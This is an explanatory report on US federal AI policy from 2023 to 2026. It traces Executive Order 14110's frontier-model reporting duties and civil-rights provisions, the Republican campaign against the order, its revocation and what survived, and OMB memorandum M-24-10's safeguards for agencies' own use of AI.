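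Other parts of Section 4 addressed how dangerous capabilities might reach people who would use them. The Commerce Department had to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, to make it harder for someone with an AI-designed pathogen to get its genetic material made. The Commerce Department also had to report on models whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot take the weights back once they are released.

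### Civil rights in courts, benefits, hiring and housing

Section 7 began with criminal justice. The Attorney General had a year to send the president a report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to recommend safeguards and limits on use, but Section 7 did not itself bar police departments from using any particular system. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had 90 days to convene the heads of federal civil-rights offices to discuss how to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination.

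The order was more specific about public benefits. States run many programs with federal money, including food assistance, and some use software to decide who is eligible. The Department of Agriculture had to issue guidance meant to ensure that applicants could appeal to a human reviewer, auditors could examine the logic behind a decision, and administrators could check whether outcomes were equitable. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a similar plan for its own programs, covering notice to recipients and regular checks for unjust denials.

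Federal agencies also had to use their civil-rights offices to prevent discrimination by AI in the programs they ran themselves. This requirement did not apply to their civil or criminal enforcement powers.

The order gave the Department of Labor a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in hiring. It gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) 180 days to explain how existing law applied to software that screens tenants or decides who sees a housing advertisement. For example, a landlord's screening tool might have a disparate impact on a protected group by rejecting people because of old criminal or eviction records.

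The credit provisions were the weakest. The order only "encouraged" two regulators, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider requiring the companies they oversee to check their lending models for bias. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators, which presidents had traditionally avoided commanding.

### What each half could compel

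| Subject | Instruction | Effect outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Large models and computing clusters | Commerce must require reports | Developers and cluster owners had to report |
| Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Commerce must propose a rule | None until the rule became final |
| Synthetic DNA | Agencies must attach a condition to research funding | Grant recipients would have to use suppliers that screen orders |
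| Critical infrastructure | Homeland Security must add AI to its safety guidelines | None unless another agency made the guidelines compulsory |
| AI in criminal justice | The Attorney General must report to the president | None |
| State-run benefits | Two departments must publish a plan and guidance | Advice to states |
| Hiring and housing | Labor and HUD must publish guidance | Advice about existing duties |
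| Credit | Two regulators may consider acting | None unless they acted |

The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from companies for national defense. Anyone who willfully disobeys a valid demand under that law risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The proposed rule for cloud companies relied on a separate law on emergency economic powers.

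Section 7, the order's civil-rights section, did not require private employers or landlords to test their software, because Congress had never given presidents a general power to impose such a requirement. The guidance issued under it explained statutes such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. HUD's guidance did not bind landlords, but a rejected tenant could still sue under existing law.

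The difference was partly a political choice, not just a result of legal limits. Since the 1960s, presidents had used their control over federal contracts to forbid contractors from discriminating, and civil-rights groups asked Biden to set binding AI rules for contractors too. The order gave contractors guidance instead.

Section 4 created the stronger new obligation, but it only required developers to report information, and that duty depended on the order. Civil-rights statutes already made discriminatory hiring and lending illegal, independently of the order. The stronger new obligation therefore did not mean that American law protected people better from advanced models than from discrimination.

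### The Blueprint and the civil-rights campaign

The rights provisions drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022. It was not binding on anyone, including the federal government. Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) lists the Blueprint's five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

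In July 2023 the White House announced that an order was on the way. On 3 August nine organizations, including the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding federal policy. They argued that the government should not use an AI system until somebody had shown that it was effective, safe and nondiscriminatory, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (2023). The American Civil Liberties Union wrote to Vice President Kamala Harris the same day in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023).

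By September more than 60 organizations had joined the call to make the AI Bill of Rights binding, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023). They wanted the policy to cover contractors and grant recipients as well as agencies, as Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Letter to White House on "AI Bill of Rights"* (2023) shows.

In its *Letter to Biden-Harris Administration on AI EO* (2023), Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and inequality, urged agencies to encourage or require companies in sensitive fields to collect or infer demographic data, protect it and test their systems regularly for disparate effects. The AI Act tried to address the same lack of demographic data by letting providers process sensitive data to find bias.

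The groups got part of what they wanted. The order described its civil-rights policy as building on the Blueprint, and it directed the Office of Management and Budget to draw on the Blueprint when setting minimum safeguards for agencies' own use of AI. The office did so in March 2024. Those safeguards did not cover everything contractors and grant recipients did with AI. The order addressed Upturn's request mainly through its encouragement to the two housing and credit regulators.

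### From company promises to compulsory reports

The frontier provisions had a shorter history. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more joined in September. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limitations. Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which says the order "built on" these commitments.

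The companies had promised that their testing would give significant attention to five subjects: weapons, cyberattacks, models' use of tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The order's interim list for compulsory reports closely follows the first four and omits the fifth. But the order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, so NIST could have brought the subject back through its guidance.

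A national defense law supports a demand for data on biological weapons much better than a demand for data on biased answers. This is a simpler explanation for the lack of bias testing than a deal to trade it away, and there is no public evidence of such a deal. Still, the effect resembles the gap that the AI Act left over bias in large models.

Safety-minded policy experts also took part in the drafting. In December 2023 Politico reported that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research organization with long-standing ties to the US military, had helped write the reporting requirements and other parts of the order. According to Best of AI's summary, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, the story was based on an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting.

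RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and senior scientist Jeff Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* cites Politico as describing both men as well-known effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement and financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. The largest recorded gift, $10.5 million, came in October 2023, the month of the order. Matheny could spend it at his discretion and divided it among a policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

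In a passage that the conservative website Liberty Nation reproduces, an AI researcher accused RAND of running an "influence operation" because it had been the first to recommend key provisions of the order instead of helping officials with their own ideas. A letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023. It also pointed out that Matheny belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic, one of the companies the order affected.

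RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organization existed to conduct and share research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had played "no role" in crafting the order, which leaves open what other staff did. In response to a later Washington Examiner article about Open Philanthropy's influence, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan said he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

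These accounts make it likely that RAND supplied ideas or wording for the reporting duty. They are weaker evidence that the duty depended on RAND, because the companies had already accepted tests on almost the same subjects in July. An executive order has no length limit, so including RAND's proposals did not require anyone to cut those of the civil-rights groups.

### What agencies completed in the first year

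By 30 October 2024, agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, more than 100 in all, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The fact sheet does not give separate totals for Section 4, on safety and security, and Section 7, on civil rights, but the deadlines that Harris and Jaikaran list would imply 21 completed actions in Section 4 and nine in Section 7.

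Stanford's researchers checked the government's claims against public evidence. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that they could confirm 11 of the 21 actions the White House called complete after 90 days, and 49 of 69 after 180 days. The last update of the tracker, in June 2024, allows a comparison of the two halves:

| Status in June 2024 | Section 4, safety and security | Section 7, civil rights |
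|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 30 | 14 |
| Requirements with a deadline | 27 | 9 |
| Deadline already past | 12 | 5 |
| Confirmed complete among those past their deadline | 7 | 4 |
| Confirmed complete in total | 8 | 5 |

Stanford HAI classed all five overdue items in Section 4 as in progress, including the two reporting duties for models and clusters, so the figures do not show that agencies neglected the frontier provisions. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in January 2024 that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey developers, but the department would not identify the companies that had to respond. By October, the White House said that companies had reported their test results, training plans and large clusters. Outsiders could not check what the reports contained or whether they were complete.

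The only overdue item in Section 7 that Stanford could not confirm was a set of recommendations on hiring technical experts for law enforcement. The others were easier to verify because they were public documents. HUD published its two guidance papers in May 2024, and the Department of Labor published its advice to contractors six months early. The Attorney General sent the criminal-justice report to the president by the anniversary, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024).

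Completing an action often meant only producing a document. For instance, NIST's guidance on managing misuse of dual-use foundation models was still a public draft at the end of 2024. Some of the year's strongest rights protections came from outside Section 7. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act that requires healthcare organizations to take steps to find and reduce discrimination from AI tools used in patient care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau approved a rule on fairness in automated home valuations. The White House listed both rules among the order's achievements, but each agency acted under statutes that Congress had passed years earlier.

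The order's safety and civil-rights halves had little reason to compete for staff. The Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy and Defense led much of the safety work in Section 4, while Justice, Labor, HUD, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services led most of the civil-rights work in Section 7. Civil-rights work seemed easier to neglect because only 64% of its requirements had deadlines, compared with 90% for safety. Stanford HAI had found that under earlier AI orders, agencies were much more likely to complete tasks with deadlines, or at least to do so verifiably. Civil-rights offices kept pace on tasks with deadlines, and the tracker shows no sign that work on advanced models delayed them.

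The order created one body on which civil-rights leaders sat with the heads of AI companies, the AI Safety and Security Board. Both groups were among its 22 founding members. The board advised the Department of Homeland Security on the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, but it could only give advice.

### Reactions to the combined order

Before the order was issued, some supporters of civil rights worried that it would treat those rights as secondary. On 11 October 2023, sixteen Democrats in Congress urged Biden to put the Blueprint into the order. They wrote that a commitment to it would show that "fundamental rights will not take a back seat" (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023).

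When the order came out, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed its attention both to advanced models and to systems already affecting people's rights. Her organization had signed the August letter, so at least one prominent member of the civil-rights coalition saw the combination as a strength. A year later, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors safeguards on advanced AI, told Axios that agencies had spent the year working hard on guidelines, memos and reports.

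Digital-rights groups were less satisfied. Progressive Hub's *Only a First Step* quotes the group Demand Progress praising Biden, but it also quotes another advocate warning that the policy would fail to address AI's biggest threats to civil rights unless it put real limits on police. That advocate was criticizing weak criminal-justice provisions, which removing the rules for advanced models would not have strengthened.

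## The campaign against the order, its revocation and what survived, 2024–2025

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel Executive Order 14110 and ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Lovelace 2024, *Washington Times*). The lobbying campaign that began the next month focused more narrowly on the reports the order required from developers of the largest models.

### Objections to the reports on large models

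Technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists hoped to stop the reporting duty before its first deadlines, according to the Politico story excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). They objected mainly to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that there was no national emergency on AI and that Congress had not written the act for this purpose. Rounds did support some government work on dangerous models, and later co-sponsored a bill to write into law the AI Safety Institute, which tests them.

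The dispute was over the purpose of the act. The act lets a president require companies to fill defense orders first, and it lets him support the production of scarce goods. It also lets the government collect information in order to use those powers. In February 2024 the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary to object. The Utah attorney general, who led the group, said a president may use the act to order the production of defense materials but not to supervise the development of a technology. On this reading, the act does not cover a report on whether a model can help make a pathogen, because such a report does not increase the production of anything.

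The administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the act. The Commerce Department had also used this power for decades to survey defense suppliers, and asking who is training large models and how they protect them resembles such a survey. No court settled the matter before the order ended. The attorneys general's accusation that the department was "gatekeeping" was weaker, because the order gave it no power to block a model.

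Combining the two subjects may have slightly weakened the legal case for the order. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a critique published by the free-market Mercatus Center, describes the order as driven by concern about broad "societal harms". A national-defense statute is an awkward basis for an order that also covers tenant screening and parole. But only the reporting section relied on that statute, and the risks it listed for testing did not include bias, so a court could have judged that section by itself.

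In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the order, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The subcommittee's Republican chair, Nancy Mace, called the reporting requirement illegal and said it might drive developers abroad. She also cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the collected data could give foreign hackers a list of targets. This objection is serious because the reports covered who held model weights and how they secured them.

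Mace did not attack the civil-rights sections. She said that anti-discrimination statutes already applied to AI, which was also the premise of most of the order's guidance on hiring and housing. She also praised the provisions on recruiting AI experts into government and buying AI from private companies.

### Objections to equity and to political bias

Critics of the administration's racial-equity policies could find those policies in the order's opening principles. The principles required AI policy to be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and the White House tied that requirement to Executive Order 14091, Biden's 2023 order on racial equity across the government.

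Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to both halves of the order at the March hearing. He argued in written testimony that Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into one for restraining it. He also complained that the order used open-ended language about algorithmic discrimination and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to police AI companies, which together could create a new regulatory regime Congress had never authorized. He found some other provisions more reasonable.

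The attorneys general connected the two kinds of objection. *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech* (Shaw, 2024) reports that they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models and pressuring those developers to do what the administration wanted. They expected officials to censor models' answers in the name of fighting disinformation. Here suspicion of the administration's politics did count against a frontier provision, but it had little to do with the order's text. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) points out that the order did not address content moderation, apart from watermarking and standards for AI-generated content. The attorneys general might have read the same motive into a Biden order that dealt only with weapons and cyberattacks.

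In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform did not cite any specific provision, and the party's national committee gave Defense One no further explanation.

The order's provisions on frontier models had more public support than its civil-rights provisions. Defense One cites an Ipsos poll from the fall of 2023 in which more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported measures such as standards and tests for safe AI. Republicans were less supportive of the order's measures on AI in criminal justice and healthcare, on research funding, and on skilled immigration, which only 39% supported.

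### Senator Cruz and the AI Safety Institute

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the existential dangers of advanced AI "all theoretical" in a statement published by the committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* (31 July 2024). He argued that rich AI companies exaggerated those dangers, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then welcomed rules that would burden their smaller competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Earlier that month, he had blamed Democrats' interest in European-style regulation on "hysterical, doomsday prophecies", according to the committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*.

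Cruz's July statement also listed bias among the dangers that he thought a new bureaucracy would claim to prevent, alongside disinformation, climate change and the annihilation of the human race. He treated civil-rights protections and rules for the most capable models as the same mistake.

The committee was voting that day on the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute. The Commerce Department had set up the institute within NIST to do work that Biden's order assigned to that agency. Unlike the order, the bill was mostly about testing and research and had no program against discrimination in hiring or housing. Under the text published by the U.S. Senate (2024), the institute would assess AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information, and NIST's director would gain no new enforcement powers. Companies could volunteer their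 foundation models for testing, and the government's testing program would give priority to risks such as autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Industry was much friendlier to the bill than to compulsory reports. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists them among more than 45 supporters, including companies, technology organizations and safety advocates. The bill's sponsors came from both parties.

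Cruz still opposed the bill. He filed dozens of amendments for the session, including one that would have replaced the whole bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). He tried to remove the institute from the bill and to bar the president from regulating AI without an act of Congress, but both attempts failed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The government-technology news site MeriTalk quotes him calling the institute "radical". He also criticized NIST's new guidance on generative AI for listing misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of historical biases among the technology's risks.

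The committee approved the bill with a Cruz amendment aimed at equity policies. According to MeriTalk, the amendment would have required the White House science office to tell agencies that their AI policies must not teach that one race or sex is inherently superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer quotes broader wording that would have stopped agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments".

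A committee with a Democratic majority therefore protected the safety institute and let through a ban on equity guidance. Supporters seem to have given up the half they valued less, or at least the half they thought they could restore later. The bill passed on a voice vote, so there is no record of how strongly any member objected. Its last listed action was on 18 December 2024, according to the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). It died when that Congress ended in January, before the presidency changed hands, even though it was voluntary, bipartisan and backed by industry.

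### Did the equity language bring down the frontier provisions?

If the equity language drew the attack and the frontier provisions fell with it, critics should have complained mainly about equity. Their statements from 2024 are more mixed:

| Critic | Reporting duty | Equity or political bias | Regulation in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Rounds | Wrong use of the Defense Production Act | | |
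| 20 attorneys general | No legal authority | Fear of censorship | Government control of a private technology |
| Nancy Mace | Illegal, and a security risk | | Could slow innovation |
| Adam Thierer | Turns the act on its head | Open-ended language on discrimination | Treats AI as guilty until proven innocent |
| Ted Cruz | | Bias among NIST's listed risks | Dangers "all theoretical" |
| Republican platform | | "Radical Leftwing ideas" | "Hinders AI Innovation" |

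None of these critics objected to the equity content alone. The most detailed objections concerned the reporting duty, and Rounds and Mace objected to it without complaining about equity. Most of the legal and economic case against the order would have remained even without Section 7, the civil-rights section.

Later events also indicate that measures on frontier models could draw opposition without a civil-rights section. Trump could have ordered a reporting duty without equity language in 2025, but did not. In May 2026 his administration postponed an order on testing models, even though the testing would have been voluntary. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had warned Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice. Trump did sign an order on frontier-model reviews in June 2026.

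The equity language let Republicans present a technical policy as part of a familiar cultural fight, and it probably made revoking the order more urgent for a new president who had promised to end diversity programs. In *Democrats Will Strangle AI with Woke Rules*, a commentary from the conservative Hudson Institute, Solon later claimed that the order would have put AI at the service of unions, educators and left-wing activists.

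Thierer told Defense One that issuing a 110-page order without Congress had politicized AI and derailed bipartisan work on legislation. He had also warned Congress that putting every AI issue in a single "mega-bill" was likely to fail, and suggested separate bills on subjects such as privacy and driverless cars. That argument applies to any large package, regardless of its equity provisions.

The order's defenders mostly defended the half that concerned them. In the Defense One article, David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that without the order agencies would not know whether their systems discriminated. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures warned that the government would lose information it needed to design good rules. The article doesn't quote either of them defending the other's provisions. A reporter's choice of quotations is weak evidence,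 but these quotations don't show the mutual support that a package is supposed to encourage.

### The revocation of 20 January 2025

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order is 59th on the list. The list also includes Executive Order 14091, the racial-equity order that Biden's AI principles had drawn on. The opening paragraph attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but does not mention AI.

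That paragraph supports the view that the AI order was revoked in a wider purge, with little thought for its separate parts. But Trump did not revoke all of Biden's technology orders. He left in place the order of 14 January 2025 on building AI data centers until he replaced it in July, according to Counsel Stack's notes on the US Code. He also left in place a cybersecurity order of 16 January, and in June he amended it, cutting some parts and keeping others. His administration was therefore willing to edit a Biden order on security, and it might have treated a separate order on dangerous models the same way. The comparison is imperfect because neither the data center order nor the cybersecurity order was a campaign target or had provoked a fight over compulsory reports to the government.

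Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions to agencies. Agencies need not start work they have not begun, and any duty that depends on the order ends. Revocation does not repeal statutes, withdraw published reports or cancel final regulations. To remove a final regulation, an agency must normally propose the change, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review, as Kaushik told Defense One. An industry source told the same publication in 2024 that most deadlines in the order had already passed, so repeal would change little except the continuing reports under the Defense Production Act.

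The revocation on 20 January therefore affected the two halves of the order differently. Most of the civil-rights section called for documents that agencies had already published, and those remained in place until someone withdrew them. The main duty in the frontier-model half was ongoing reporting, which lost its basis immediately.

Three days after Trump revoked Biden's order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required three advisers, on science, AI and national security, to review everything agencies had done under it. They had to identify actions that might obstruct a new policy of "global AI dominance", meant to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The new order also required changes to the White House's guidance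 on agencies' own use of AI, which the administration replaced in April.

This review separated the civil-rights protections from the rules for the most capable models, which the revocation had not done. Officials who wanted to keep testing whether models could help people make bioweapons could defend the tests as national security. The policy gave them no comparable reason to keep guidance on algorithmic discrimination, and the order's introduction said AI must be free from "engineered social agendas".

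Agencies had frozen work under Biden's order even before Trump issued his new one, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025). AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, could not tell whether visa policies for skilled workers and entrepreneurs would be rescinded. The revocation did not end the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in a 2015 order, which Biden's order had amended. Trump informed Congress in March 2025 that the emergency continued.

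### What happened to each provision

| Provision | On 20 January 2025 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | In force under the order; permanent rule proposed | Duty under the order ended; no final rule |
| Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies | Rule proposed | No final rule |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Framework for federally funded buyers | Trump ordered a replacement and kept screening as a goal |
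| AI Safety Institute | Testing models by agreement with developers | Renamed, still testing by agreement |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | In use; NIST under instructions to cut certain subjects |
| Hiring guidance for federal contractors | Published | Labor Department removed it |
| Guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | Published | HUD withdrew it |
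| Fairness checks in credit | Encouraged by the order | Encouragement ended; regulator withdrew related guidance |
| Rules on AI in patient care and home valuation | Final | In force |

The Commerce Department had proposed its permanent reporting rule in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on models above the order's general compute threshold and on the largest computing clusters, including those they planned within six months. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. If it had finished the rule before the election, Trump's officials would have needed a new rulemaking to remove it. The dispute over the Defense Production Act would have given them easy grounds, but the reporting duty would have stayed in force for a while after the order was revoked.

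The AI Safety Institute survived because Biden's order had not created it by name, and the Commerce Secretary could keep it, close it or change its purpose. Its director left in February 2025. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners new terms that dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

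CAISI kept much of the institute's work under the new name. It would remain the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also took on the study of foreign AI systems, and in September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It no longer had any role in making models fair. Developers still had no duty to give it anything, as under Biden.

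NIST's risk framework had an even stronger legal basis. Congress had required it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. It lists managing harmful bias as one feature of trustworthy AI. Biden's order had only added companion documents, including the guidance on generative AI that Cruz criticized.

Civil-rights guidance fared worse. On 21 January 2025 Trump revoked a 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors. The Labor Department took down its AI advice to contractors, most of which relied on that order. In May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including advice on how lenders must explain a credit denial based on a complex algorithm. HUD withdrew its two papers in September. In November the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from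 its fair-lending rules.

Applicants, tenants and borrowers could still sue, but they lost an official explanation of how their rights apply to software, which made it harder to persuade a company to change a tool without a lawsuit. The rules on patient care and home valuation were harder to undo because they had gone through full rulemaking. Both took effect during 2025, under a president who opposed the policy behind them.

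### The AI Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy required by Executive Order 14179. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, including one to speed up permits for data centers, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*.

The plan addressed many of the same subjects as Biden's frontier provisions. It called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and for agencies to recruit experts to do such work. It backed research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. It also proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But it did not bring back compulsory reports on training runs, security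 or test results, and it paired these measures with a general push to remove regulation.

The plan did the opposite for the civil-rights half. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk framework. NIST had not published a revised framework by the end of 2025. The plan included no program against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing or credit, although it supported action against malicious deepfakes, including fake evidence in court.

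One of the three orders, Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that the developer has not deliberately built partisan judgments into the model's answers, except where the user asks for them. Contracts must let the government charge a vendor the cost of removing a model if the vendor breaks these terms.

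Biden's civil-rights provisions addressed tools that gave some groups worse results in job applications or benefits claims. The 2025 order also addresses bias, but in the content of a chatbot's answers. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order covers only language models and does not require agencies to compare outcomes, so a CV-ranking tool that rejected qualified women at twice the rate of men could comply with it.

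After the order was revoked, officials kept a voluntary version of its rules for the most capable models and reversed direction on civil-rights protections. This gives supporters of the frontier rules only partial evidence that those rules would have done better alone from the start. The measures that survived were the ones companies had accepted willingly, while the compulsory one had strong opponents of its own.

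### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

Trump's list of revocations did not include another Biden policy that combined civil-rights protections with rules for the most capable models. This was a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had called for and Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two such models before their release for risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

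An accompanying framework contained the rights provisions. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex or religion. It also barred agencies from removing human control over a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Other sensitive uses required a risk assessment, testing and human oversight, unless an official granted a waiver. These limits mattered because the White House's ordinary guidance on agencies' use of AI did not cover national security systems.

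Trump's first-day order sent all of Biden's national security memoranda to a separate review. The National Security Advisor had 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to recommend which ones to rescind. Executive Order 14179 also made the AI memorandum subject to review, because Biden's revoked order had called for it. The administration announced no rescission during 2025, so on the public record the memorandum outlasted Biden's order by at least eleven months.

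It is harder to judge whether agencies still follow the memorandum, because a president can amend or replace it in a classified document without publicly revoking it. The institute named in its testing provisions has been renamed CAISI and has other priorities, and the AI Action Plan gave it a similar testing role without relying on the memorandum. The plan does not replace the memorandum's limits on surveillance and discrimination. If the memorandum has lapsed in practice, the testing can continue without it, but those limits would depend on older laws and each agency's own rules.

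## Rules for the US government's own use of AI, 2024–2026

In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how the executive branch runs, to write guidance on federal agencies' use of AI that addressed bias. A 2022 act repeated the requirement because OMB had not yet complied. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then called for minimum safeguards wherever federal AI affects people's rights or safety, and OMB issued them on 28 March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. President Trump later revoked the order, but the two statutes still required OMB to have some guidance in place.

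*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the safeguards to a decade of civil-rights research and advocacy, through the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so the account is well informed but not neutral. It describes OMB's difficulty in writing rules specific enough for agencies to follow but general enough to cover both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that assesses veterans' risk of suicide.

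M-24-10 bound agencies, including the independent regulators that Biden's order could only encourage. It created no rights for the public, so someone wrongly denied a benefit could not sue an agency for skipping a required step.

### Which uses the 2024 memorandum covered

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined two categories of federal AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organization, and that decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

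OMB also listed 14 groups of uses it presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 it presumed to be rights-impacting. The safety list included controlling dams and power grids, moving vehicles and robots, handling hazardous chemicals, and protecting election systems. The rights list included facial recognition by police, risk scores for asylum seekers, tenant screening, hiring, credit scoring, and decisions on benefits. Both lists included medical diagnosis and treatment.

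The memorandum did not apply to AI in national security systems or to most basic research, and the intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. It also did not bind states that run benefit programs with federal money. OMB only encouraged agencies to consider the practices when setting conditions for federal funding.

### What agencies had to do, and how they could avoid it

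Nine practices applied to both categories. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have it reviewed by someone who had not helped develop it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, reassess its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks, train the staff who used it, keep people accountable for significant decisions, and explain the system to the public in plain language.

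Six more practices applied only to rights-impacting AI:

- Test for discrimination and reduce it.
- Consult the communities the system would affect.
- Keep checking for discrimination after the system is in use.
- Notify people when the AI contributes to a decision against them.
- Offer human review and a possible remedy to those who contest a decision.
- Let people choose a human instead of the AI, where practicable.

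Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. OMB could extend the deadline once, by up to a year, for a use that could not feasibly meet it. An agency's chief AI officer, a post that Biden's order required, could also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could also decide that a use on one of OMB's lists did not meet the definition. That decision required a documented risk assessment of the particular system, a report to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allowed, a public summary.

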